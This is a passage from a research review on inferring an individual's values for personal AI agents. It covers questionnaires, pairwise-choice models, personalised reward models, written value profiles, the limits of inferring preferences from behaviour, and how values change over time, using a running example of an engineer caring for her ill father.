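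People also differ in how much of the scale they use. Someone who answers only 3 or 4 will have centred scores close to zero, while someone who answers only 1 or 6 will seem to have strong priorities. Comparing the order of the scores instead of their size avoids this problem, but a tiny difference between two scores can then count as much as a large one.

Finally, the items describe goals without trade-offs. The engineer can say that she closely resembles both a woman who cares for her family and one who wants to succeed, because neither item requires her to give anything up. Her answers do not show how much salary she would trade for an extra evening with her father, or which actions would serve her values. The circle can mislead here because it puts caring and achievement in opposed groups, while the better-paid job serves both for her.

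### General and context-specific lists

One response to this abstractness is to ask about values specific to the decision being made. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues give the example of a municipality planning its energy supply. They expect residents to find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction, and they expect policy makers to learn more from the answer.

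Their method, Axies, derives a list of such values from what people have written about a subject:

1. Several annotators work separately through a collection of opinions. Software shows each of them the opinion least like those the group has already seen and the values that annotator has already named, so that a small sample covers a wide range.
2. For each opinion, an annotator asks which values lie behind it and adds a name and keywords to a personal list. The annotator stops when new opinions no longer change the list.
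3. The group then combines its lists. The software presents the two most similar values first, and the annotators merge them, reword them or leave them alone.
4. The annotators write a goal for each remaining value. For example, someone who holds the Covid value "economic prosperity" wants to be able to afford what they need.

Two groups of three researchers applied Axies to 59,461 Dutch opinions on lifting Covid restrictions and 3,221 on local energy policy. The researchers worked individually for a little over an hour on average, and combining their lists of values took up to two hours. The Covid lists included mental health, economic security and belonging to a group. The energy lists included technical reliability and local benefit.

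Two policy experts then rated how much it would help a policy maker to know citizens' preferences about each value, without knowing which list the value came from. Liscio and colleagues compared the ratings with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a value from the first list gets a higher rating than one from the second, minus the chance of the reverse. On Covid policy, the Covid values were rated higher than Schwartz's ten original values, with a delta of 0.66. On energy policy, the energy values were also rated higher than Schwartz's, with a delta of 0.92.

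The specific values did not carry over to the other topic, though. On energy policy, the Covid values were no more useful than Schwartz's (0.07). On Covid policy, the energy values did worse than Schwartz's (−0.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. A personal agent handles job offers, medical appointments and family disputes, so its developer would need many specific lists or a general one to fall back on.

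The comparison relies on only two experts, both with a background in policy, who discussed their conceptual disagreements before giving their final ratings. They judged whether a value would help someone make policy for a population, not whether it would predict an individual's choice. Axies produces a list of values that matter in a context, but someone must still find out how one person ranks them. For the engineer, a useful list might separate "paying for a parent's care" from "being there in person", both of which the general questionnaire puts under caring. Her own messages could supply those distinctions. Liscio and colleagues cite work by Boyd and colleagues in which values drawn from free text covered real-world behaviour better than questionnaire scores did.

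### Predicting a person's other survey answers

A large survey is another way to widen coverage, because the same people answer questions about many parts of life. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called IndieValueCatalog from the World Values Survey, which covers political, religious, economic and social questions. They turned 253 questions into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death" and recorded which ones each of about 93,000 people had chosen, an average of 242 statements per person.

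The task resembles an agent's problem because a model reads 50 to 200 of a person's statements and then has to pick that person's answers to 39 questions it has not seen. Jiang and colleagues tested 800 people with three sets of held-out questions. They scored both a broad version of the answers, which mostly separates agreement from disagreement, and a detailed version that keeps degrees such as "very" and "somewhat" satisfied.

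| Method | Broad answers correct | Detailed answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

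Given 200 statements about a person's outlook, GPT-4o did worse than the average baseline. With the same number of statements, a much smaller model that Jiang and colleagues trained on other people's answers beat the baseline by almost ten points. So did a simple method that finds the respondents who share the most answers with the person and takes their majority view. As in the studies of simulated survey participants, the data contained information that a language model without such training did not use. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may extract more.

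Demographics raised GPT-4o's accuracy on broad answers by 5.5 points when it had no other information, almost as much as 50 value statements did. Once the model had value statements, adding demographics made no statistically significant difference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographic facts cannot replace a description of someone's values. On detailed answers, however, GPT-4o did better with demographics alone than with 200 value statements. The trained model's 60.6% suggests that the statements were informative but GPT-4o had trouble using a long list of them.

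A good score on this task does not show that a model knows a person's values. Some of the statements concern trust in strangers or satisfaction with life, which are attitudes or feelings rather than values. The majority answer also pools respondents from more than 70 countries, so a model can beat it partly by working out where someone probably lives. For the engineer, the most common answer in her own country would be a tougher baseline. The questions are also static and abstract, as Jiang and colleagues note, and respondents did not have to act on their answers.

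### Giving a model the relevant part of a profile

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Rashon Poole and Farnaz Jahanbakhsh tested whether a questionnaire profile can change the advice a model gives. They started with 959 profiles from a nationally representative US sample that had answered the 57-item questionnaire. They kept 152 that differed as much as possible, eight for each value that can rank highest in a profile.

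Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas for the study. In each one, a person describes a conflict between two values from different groups of the circle and asks for advice. Other models checked that both sides were defensible. The study used most of the dilemmas to build the method and 132 for the final test. Such conflicts also occur in real conversations. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests to chatbots, Poole and Jahanbakhsh identified 92 that sought personal advice, and 23 of those contained a conflict between values.

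Their system does not use the whole profile for every dilemma. A model first rates each value's relevance to the dilemma as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies this rating by the person's centred score. With invented scores for the engineer's job decision:

| Value | Profile score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Achievement | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Security | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

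The system takes the two highest products, here caring and achievement, and instructs the model to give advice consistent with them. Achievement is her highest score, but caring has the higher product because it is more relevant to the dilemma. The system also names up to two relevant values with negative scores, here security, as lower priorities.

Under this rule, the prompt describes her as strongly valuing both caring and achievement but includes no instructions for when they conflict. As written, the formula ranks irrelevant values, whose product is zero, above any relevant value that she rates below her own average. If caring were the only relevant value with a positive score, the second target would be a value irrelevant to the decision. The relevance ratings are also the same for everyone, although the engineer's colleague might see the same two offers mainly as a question of independence.

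To score the advice, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, rated on the questionnaire's 1-to-6 scale how strongly each response expressed each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then computed the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's profile, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. A correlation of 1 means the values were in the same order in both, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

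| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full profile | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Relevant values only | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 |
| Relevant values and activation steering | 0.478 | 0.543 | not tested |
| Relevant values and added training | 0.522 | 0.593 | not tested |

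Activation steering adds a direction to the model's internal state as it writes. The researchers computed this direction from responses that do and do not express a value. The added training used similar pairs of responses to produce a small set of extra weights for each value. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so Gemini has no result for them. On Qwen, a well-chosen prompt achieved most of the effect of training, so a model that follows instructions well may gain less from training.

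Demographics made practically no difference. They had helped in IndieValueCatalog, but its participants came from all over the world, while these participants were all Americans, described by age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the shorter prompt's advantage to its focus on relevant values. Their further test suggests that naming the person's lower priorities, which tells the model what they would give up for the higher ones, matters at least as much. When they removed that clause, agreement on Llama fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile.

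Self-enhancement values, such as dominance and resources, were the hardest for the models to express. On Qwen, agreement for people who put dominance first rose from −0.04 without a profile to 0.52 with added training. For those who put concern for all people first, it rose from 0.17 to 0.68. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' ordinary training makes them cautious and considerate of others, so similar priorities are easier for them to express. An ambitious user would therefore get a less faithful agent than a charitable user with an equally accurate profile.

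None of the conditions gave the model the average profile or another participant's profile. One average profile is unlikely to have suited all the participants, because the study chose very different people, but the study still lacks a reassignment test.

The larger uncertainty is in the scoring. The questionnaire, the instructions to the model and the scale for judging its responses all used the same list of 19 values. The relevance ratings helped choose the target values and also determined which values counted towards the score. To check the rater, Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to judge 510 responses. The model's 3,060 ratings correlated with theirs at 0.48, which is moderate agreement on a task where people often disagree. The human readers rated the targeted values slightly higher in the personalised responses, at an average of 4.62 out of 6 compared with 4.44. They saw only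 responses from the prompting method, so no human readers confirmed the value ratings behind the best result, 0.522, which came from a different method.

In one published example, a person who delivers medicine to elderly neighbours and helps a sister with newborn twins is offered a six-month funded residency. Without a value profile, the model recommended staying. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave it the profile of a participant who highly valued achievement and self-direction, it recommended accepting the residency. This advice fits the participant's questionnaire answers, but nobody asked the participant whether it was right.

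## Choices, ratings and behaviour records

Unlike questionnaire answers, choices do not depend on how people describe themselves. An agent that handles someone's messages and orders can record that person's choices without asking anything. The developer then has to infer the person's values from those choices.

### From choices to scores

Suppose the engineer asks an assistant about her father's prognosis, gets one candid reply and one gentle reply, and picks the one she prefers. Researchers usually turn such choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every option a score r and sets the probability of choosing A over B to

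P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, it is 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the model cannot show whether she likes both replies or neither.

A developer can fit the model to one person. If the engineer picks the candid reply in eight of ten similar pairs, the estimated difference is log(8/2), or about 1.4. But ten choices are weak evidence, because someone choosing at random would pick either kind of reply at least eight times about 11% of the time. If she picks the candid reply all ten times, the estimate is infinite, because no finite difference gives a probability of 100%.

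The model also cannot separate how strongly people prefer something from how consistently they choose it. Many versions multiply the difference in scores by a consistency parameter, β, so a difference of 2 with a β of 0.5 predicts the same choices as a difference of 1 with a β of 1. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) avoids the problem by assuming that β is known and the same for everyone.

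In AI training, a neural network called a reward model computes the score from the text of a reply, so it can also score replies that nobody has compared. According to *PerSPL* (2026), most reward models are trained on comparisons pooled from everyone and learn a single standard for a good reply.

### What pooling hides

Suppose 100 people each make one anonymous choice between a candid and a gentle reply, and they split 50 to 50. They may all have chosen at random, or half of them may always want candour and the other half gentleness. The data are the same either way. A second choice by each person tells these cases apart:

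| What people do | Share choosing candour | Two choices by the same person agree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Half always want candour, half always want gentleness | 50% | 100% |
| Half choose candour 80% of the time, half 20% | 50% | 68% |
| Everyone finds the replies equally good but has to pick one | 50% | 50% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a general proof that anonymous forced choices reveal the average preference but not how much of the disagreement is lasting. Repeated choices do reveal this, through the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier choice. In the third row, these rates are 50% and 32%, so the gap is 18 points. It would be zero if there were no lasting differences.

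Repeats cannot distinguish the first row from the last, so people need a third option, such as "no preference". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with a related argument for collecting three-way answers. A developer can reasonably average answers if people choose at random, but should personalise if the differences between people are lasting. If there is a tie, the developer may need to have the system ask the user.

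Saravanan and colleagues tested their result only on synthetic data, so their tests do not show how much lasting disagreement there is among real people. The proof also assumes that a person's two choices are independent given their stable preference, an assumption that fails if people remember their first choice.

Even when repeated choices reveal a lasting split between people, it takes several to show which side a particular person is likely to be on. Suppose half of all people choose at random, a quarter always want candour and a quarter always want gentleness. If the engineer picks candour twice in a row, the probability that she always wants it is only 67%. After five such choices in a row, it is 94%.

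Pooling can also favour an option that few people want most. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader:

| Reader | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

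The medium summary has the lowest average score, but under the Bradley-Terry model it wins 50.3% of pooled comparisons against each alternative, so a model trained on the pooled choices would rank it first. This happens because two types mildly prefer it in each comparison, and the choices barely reflect how strongly the third type objects.

The pooled ranking can also depend on which options people compared. Shirali and colleagues estimated scores from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 of these questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the pooled ranking, even with unlimited data.

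They also prove that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal which option has the highest average score across different types of people, and they credit two earlier papers with narrower versions of the theorem. Their aim is a single system that serves everybody, but the theorem also matters for a personal agent. It implies that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal each person's scores, because anyone who had those scores could calculate the average.

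### How many choices each person must make

Public comparison data usually contain few choices per person. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. They show that ranking chatbots by average score requires only a modest number of repeats per person and task. This number grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest gap between two chatbots. The result applies only to the population's ranking, not to any individual's.

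Adding more people does not always make up for few choices from each. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) assumes that each person has an ideal point and prefers items close to it, and that everyone shares one way of measuring distance. If the items vary along d dimensions with no special structure and each person makes d comparisons or fewer, even infinitely many people reveal nothing about the shared distance measure, because each new person adds another unknown ideal point.

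Personalised reward models reduce the number of choices they need by assuming that people differ in only a few ways. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) writes a person's score for a reply as a weighted sum:

r(reply) = λ₁φ₁(reply) + λ₂φ₂(reply) + … + λⱼφⱼ(reply)

The base scores φ come from many people's data. For a new user, the system only has to estimate the weights λ, and it uses its uncertainty about them to choose which pair of replies to show next. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a distribution for each new user instead of a single best guess. Neither approach can represent a priority that no base score captures, however many choices the person makes.

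Recent studies vary widely in how much data they collect from each new user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows 50 comparisons of summaries. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested its method on human users with 5 or 10 comparisons of answers about food and 10 or 20 comparisons of images. It reports that the gains it had found with simulated users carried over to human users.

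Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, compared several personalised models with a pooled one. Their own model, P-GenRM, infers a short description of the user and a set of scoring rules from past choices, then predicts which of two replies the user preferred. These are the accuracy figures for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, using data from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by participants:

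| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| GPO, personalised | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| VPL, personalised | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL, personalised | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| P-GenRM, personalised | 72.7% | 65.3% |

Three of the four personalised models did worse than a model that ignores who is choosing. P-GenRM scored only two points higher than that model on PRISM, even though the benchmark includes only users whose choices suit personalisation. Zhang and colleagues work at Alibaba and tested their own model against their own implementations of competing models, so an independent comparison might give different results.

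Data from similar users improved P-GenRM's accuracy only when combined with the person's own data. When the system averaged 16 scores based on the user's history with 8 based on similar users, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose to 75.9%. With scores based on similar users alone, accuracy fell to 66.9%, slightly below that of the pooled model.

### From ratings to a written profile

A list of weights is hard for the engineer to check. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, instead turn a person's past ratings into a written description. Their system has two parts:

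1. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a rater's answers and writes a description of the values that might explain them, such as a strong belief in individual liberty.
2. Another, the decoder, reads only that description and a new question, and estimates the probability of each possible answer.

The researchers trained the decoder on half the raters and tested it on the other half. They also trained versions that received the rater's demographics, the raw past ratings or nothing about the rater.

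To compare these, they measured how much each kind of information reduced the decoder's average loss, which is −log of the probability it gave the rater's actual answer. Suppose the decoder gives the engineer's answer a probability of 50% without information about her, 80% with her profile and 90% with her raw ratings. In base 2, the losses are 1, 0.32 and 0.15 bits. The profile provides 0.68 bits of usable information and the raw ratings 0.85, so the profile preserves 80% of the usable information in the ratings.

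This measure has a built-in average baseline, because the decoder that receives no information about the rater has still learned how other people tend to answer.

On the four largest datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70% of the usable information in the raw ratings. Profiles contained more information than demographics on every dataset that allowed the comparison except OpinionQA, where political affiliation is highly predictive. Sorensen and colleagues generally got the best predictions by combining profiles with demographics.

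The 70% is a share of what the decoder could learn from the ratings, and that may be only a small part of what the rater values. In two of the four datasets, raters judged whether text is toxic or hateful, so some profiles describe a tolerance for profanity, which is closer to an attitude than to a value. A third dataset, ValuePrism, has no human raters in this study. The researchers treated each value, right or duty in it as if it were a person.

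They also tested how individual the profiles needed to be. They picked a few profiles to share among all the raters and gave each rater the one that best fitted their past ratings. On OpinionQA and the toxicity dataset, eight shared profiles predicted answers about as well as a separate profile for each rater, and two preserved more than half of the usable information. So on those datasets, the profiles mostly identified which kind of rater someone was. A developer could run the same check on a personal agent by replacing the engineer's profile with the closest of eight standard ones. If the agent's decisions stay equally accurate, the personal details in her profile aren't making them more accurate.

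A written profile does let her find and correct mistakes. In one check, a language model had to match two profiles to two sets of predicted answers. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, so the predictions mostly changed as a reader would expect from the wording of the profiles. The researchers left it to future work to test whether people feel that their own profiles represent them.

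### When a value coincides with a surface feature

An encoder can also pick the wrong explanation for a pattern. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare assistant whose user always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments. These doctors all happen to be family doctors. The assistant may learn that the user values having a say in treatment, or only that the user likes family doctors.

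The benchmark deliberately pairs each value with a surface feature. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by a fictional user who, for example, always picks avoiding harm in formal language over justice in informal language. The test then swaps the features, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language. The values come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and from Schwartz's theory.

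Across about 105,000 predictions, the nine models followed the value 30% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, and every model scored below that. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

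More examples made no difference, which is unsurprising because each one contained the same coincidence. The examples fit a user who cares about harm and a user who likes formal language equally well, so predicting the surface feature is not strictly a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this and call their design a worst case. The benchmark measures which preference a model assumes when the examples support both equally. People identified the value-based choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, so this doesn't show that people would have inferred it from the examples.

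The models also did well when they were told which values the options expressed, but they had difficulty inferring the value from a pattern of choices. A developer can therefore state the value in the prompt, if the user has confirmed it, or ask the user to choose between options that separate features which occurred together in earlier choices. A developer would learn more about the healthcare user from one choice between a surgeon who explains everything and a family doctor who rushes than from forty more visits to family doctors who are patient.

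### Why the same behaviour fits many values

Besides surface features, false beliefs, limited options, habit and forgetfulness can explain a choice that seems to reflect a value. Suppose the engineer always buys her father's medicine from an expensive pharmacy. She may put his safety above saving money. But she may also believe, wrongly, that cheaper pharmacies sell fakes, have found only one that delivers to his village, order there out of habit, or have forgotten to cancel a subscription. The receipts would be the same in each case. If the cause is the false belief or the subscription, an agent that keeps ordering from the same pharmacy would repeat her mistake, and switching would help her.

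More choices do not necessarily solve this. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) shows that even when a person chooses without error, a large but finite set of choices may not closely approximate their preferences. The paper gives conditions under which it does, but numerical scores are harder to recover than the ranking.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a more general argument in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe behaviour as the product of two unknowns: what a person wants, and a "planner" that turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases and errors. Anyone who observes only the behaviour can explain it with many different pairs. At least three fit whatever the engineer does:

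- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of what she does.
- She wants nothing, and her actions are mere reflexes.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists normally choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this does not exclude the absurd pairs, which are nearly as simple as any explanation can be because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account has to separate her values from her biases, so it is probably more complicated.

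All three pairs also predict the same actions, even in situations nobody has observed. Testing an agent against the engineer's held-out decisions therefore cannot distinguish the pairs. They differ only in what they imply would help her, so the argument matters most for an agent that is supposed to avoid her mistakes.

One reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann accept, is to add assumptions that cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The Bradley-Terry model already assumes that people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it. This rules out the perfectly irrational engineer, but it counts every systematic error as a preference. For example, her forgotten subscription would raise the expensive pharmacy's score each month.

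Another reply is to learn about the planner separately. Rohin Shah and colleagues explored this with simulated agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). If the goal of some tasks is known, a system can learn what errors the simulated agent makes on them and allow for those errors when the goal is unknown. For example, an AI agent could learn what errors the engineer makes when she looks for the cheapest train ticket, then allow for them when it interprets how she chooses a nurse. This works only if she makes similar errors in both tasks.

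The most practical response for a personal agent is to ask the person. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that several values could explain the same ratings and that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily, so they suggest letting people edit their profiles. An edit is also behaviour, and using it as evidence assumes that the engineer knows why she chose the pharmacy and reports it sincerely. This assumption is much weaker than treating every purchase as an expression of her values, but it may still fail, as the problems with questionnaires show. The argument therefore shows that values can't be inferred from behaviour without any assumptions, but not how accurate an inference can be under reasonable ones.

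### Clicks, purchases and browsing records

Behaviour records cover more of daily life than any set of comparisons, but they contain less information about each choice. A comparison shows both options, while a browsing history shows the page the engineer opened and usually not the ones she passed over. A purchase also depends on her income and on what was in stock.

Engagement, meaning clicks, likes and time spent, can also differ from what people endorse. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They compared the tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected for users with the most recent tweets from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. The algorithm showed more angry and hostile political content. Users did not prefer the political tweets it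 selected, and they said the hostile ones made them feel worse about their political opponents. The study covers one platform and reports averages across users, but it shows that a personal agent that treats clicks as approval could learn what provokes the engineer and give her more of it.

Behaviour records also expose private information. If she reads about her father's illness, the record shows his diagnosis and perhaps his hospital. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much detail an agent needs. Its system records browsing and lets the user share it as page titles, addresses and summaries, as extracted keywords, or as categories from a fixed list. Keywords could still include the illness. Sharing only categories leaves out any name that isn't on the list, but a category such as a health topic may also be sensitive.

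The researchers gave each form to a holiday-planning agent. A language model then rated the plans from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the user's interests, how novel they were and how well the agent justified them.

| What the agent received | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 |
| Profile (name, age, date of birth, gender and address) | 3.30 |
| Profile and detailed categories | 4.20 |
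| Profile and best set of keywords | 4.27 |
| Profile and full browsing history | 4.32 |

In the headline result, categories achieve 97.2% of the score for full browsing history, but the profile alone, without any browsing data, already achieves 76%. Categories provide 88% of the improvement that full history adds to the profile, a large share given how much less detail they contain.

The histories came from eight people playing 20 fictional characters, each with assigned interests such as golf or hot springs. Broad categories suit such interests, but they might not distinguish someone who reads about care homes out of devotion from someone who reads about them out of guilt. The rating model had the full browsing history when it rated every plan, which may favour the agent that had the same history. In a preliminary check, its ratings correlated with the average human ratings at only 0.45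 to 0.53.

Maeda and colleagues ranked the three forms by privacy based on their design and did not test how much an outsider could infer from each. In the experiment, a cloud-based model had to read the detailed history to produce the categories, as a stand-in for future models that could run on a user's own device. Until a model does this step on the device, the company that makes the categories still receives everything they are meant to hide.

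## Values that change, conflict or depend on the situation

Questionnaires, choices and browsing records describe a person at the time they were collected. Suppose the engineer tells her agent in March that she would take the city job over the one near her father. In June the agent shows her the same two offers, and she picks the job near her father. The two answers alone don't show whether her values have changed or which answer the agent should follow.

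### Four causes of a changed answer

| Cause | What might have happened | Data that can reveal it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | She was tired and misread an offer | The same questions again within days | Average her answers |
| A different situation | The neighbour who looked in on her father moved away | The same dilemma with one circumstance changed | Store the circumstance with the priority |
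| Real change | Since his second stroke, time with him matters more to her than it did | The same questions every year, at least three times | Replace the old profile |
| A view still forming | She had never thought the decision through | Answers before and after reflection | Ask again before acting |

A developer always needs the quick retests, because they show how much the person's answers vary when nothing has happened. Suppose she makes ten similar job decisions in each of two situations. She picks the city job nine times when a neighbour looks in on her father every day, and twice when nobody does. That difference is much larger than her inconsistency within either situation, so the neighbour's visits affect her choice, although her values may be the same in both. An agent that pooled the 20 answers would record a preference of 11 to 9 for the city job, which doesn't describe her in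 either situation.

### The same dilemma, asked again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, with their details reordered to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse.

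People departed from their own usual choice 1% of the time or less on three cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on three contested cases. (The paper's summary of both studies gives 10% to 18%.) Two answers picked at random from the same person differ more often than that, because either one may be the exception. For the least stable case, the published average and spread imply that they differed about 20% of the time.

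Haste does not seem to explain the reversals. On the contested cases, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in one case. Reversals were also more common when a person's choices as a whole implied that the two patients had similar claims.

Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on the 60 choices each person made in each session, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to so few choices, since even models of an artificial participant who always followed one rule agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. The models of different people also had an advantage, because each was trained on all of a person's sessions. Still,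 models from two of a person's sessions did not agree much more than models of two different people.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with more people and with patients who differed in up to eight ways. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions. Depending on the case, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious than those who dropped out, so the rate among ordinary users could be higher.

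The researchers also fitted a model to each session and found two large groups of people. The 147 people in the first group gave steady answers and relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. The 153 in the second reversed more answers and changed how much weight they gave to different features. Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the second group than for the first. In three of four comparisons, errors for the second group also rose with the number of choices since training.

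The first group may have grown tired and begun to ignore details, in which case an agent should follow their early answers. Or practice may have taught them what they cared about, which would make their later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices cannot show which explanation is right, even when collected over several sessions, because they don't include the person's reasons.

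*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation in which two participants, when they had to explain their view, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. Four others said they needed more information, which might change their initial judgement. Retesting these people without asking for their reasons might have recorded the same first impression twice and made it look like a settled view.

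People also reverse their moral judgments outside kidney allocation. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others. Neither kidney study varied the setting, so their results don't show how much a person's priorities depend on it. Both repeated at least some cases within a session as well as across sessions. If people reversed themselves as often within a session as days apart, that would point to noise, but the published stability scores combine the two kinds of repeat.

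### Value scores over years

Two weeks is too short to detect most lasting changes in values. Longer studies usually report rank-order stability, measured as the correlation between people's scores for a value on two occasions.

| People | Time between measurements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier samples with no particular life changes | 1 month | About 0.90 |
| Earlier samples with no particular life changes | 2 years | About 0.60 |
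| School pupils and students, three samples | 3 months to about a year | 0.48 to 0.76 |
| 135 Australian adults | 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58 |
| 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 and over | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 on average |
| The same Dutch people | 12 years | 0.44 on average |

The first four rows come from *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues), which takes the first two from an earlier review. The Dutch figures come from *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022).

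Most of the instability in the Dutch data is probably not lasting change. The average correlation was barely lower over three years (0.525, from 2017 to 2020) than over one (0.532, from 2008 to 2009). If all the inconsistency over these short gaps were noise, people's underlying priorities 12 years apart would correlate at about 0.83 (the observed 0.44 divided by 0.53). The true figure may be lower, because some of the short-term inconsistency could be real change.

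Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61 overall, lowest for Millennials (0.48) and highest for baby boomers (0.64). Part of each correlation comes from an order that most people share, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so one person's ranking in 2008 would also resemble a stranger's in 2020.

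Younger adults' values change more than older adults' do. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed two German samples for 18 and 26 years and found that all values changed up to the age of 40. Such long studies are rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only two research teams, Smallenbroek's and Leijen's, that had taken a true lifespan approach to adults.

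Two measurements are not enough to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. If the engineer's caring scores in three successive years are 5, 3 and 5, the drop was probably temporary. If they are 5, 3 and 3, she may have changed for good, though the first score could also have been the exception. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, apply this logic to whole samples, where lasting change makes neighbouring measurements more alike than distant ones. They used 536 datasets from a US survey, each with three measurements about two years apart. A model in which each person's answers vary around a fixed point fitted better in 71% of the datasets, and a model with lasting change fitted better in 16%. The data were answers about attitudes and behaviour, not value scores, and the method cannot identify which people changed.

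Lersch (2023) argues in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* that short studies miss the changes that follow major life transitions. Using longer-running data, Lersch found lasting changes within people, but they were small compared with the stable differences between people. Answers also fluctuated substantially from year to year.

### What life events predict

*Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* lists earlier studies that link changes in values to serious illness, war, migration and terrorist attacks. Bardi and colleagues gave each participant in their Australian sample points for life events since the first questionnaire, from 20 for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. Participants with more points tended to change their values more, but the correlation was only 0.25.

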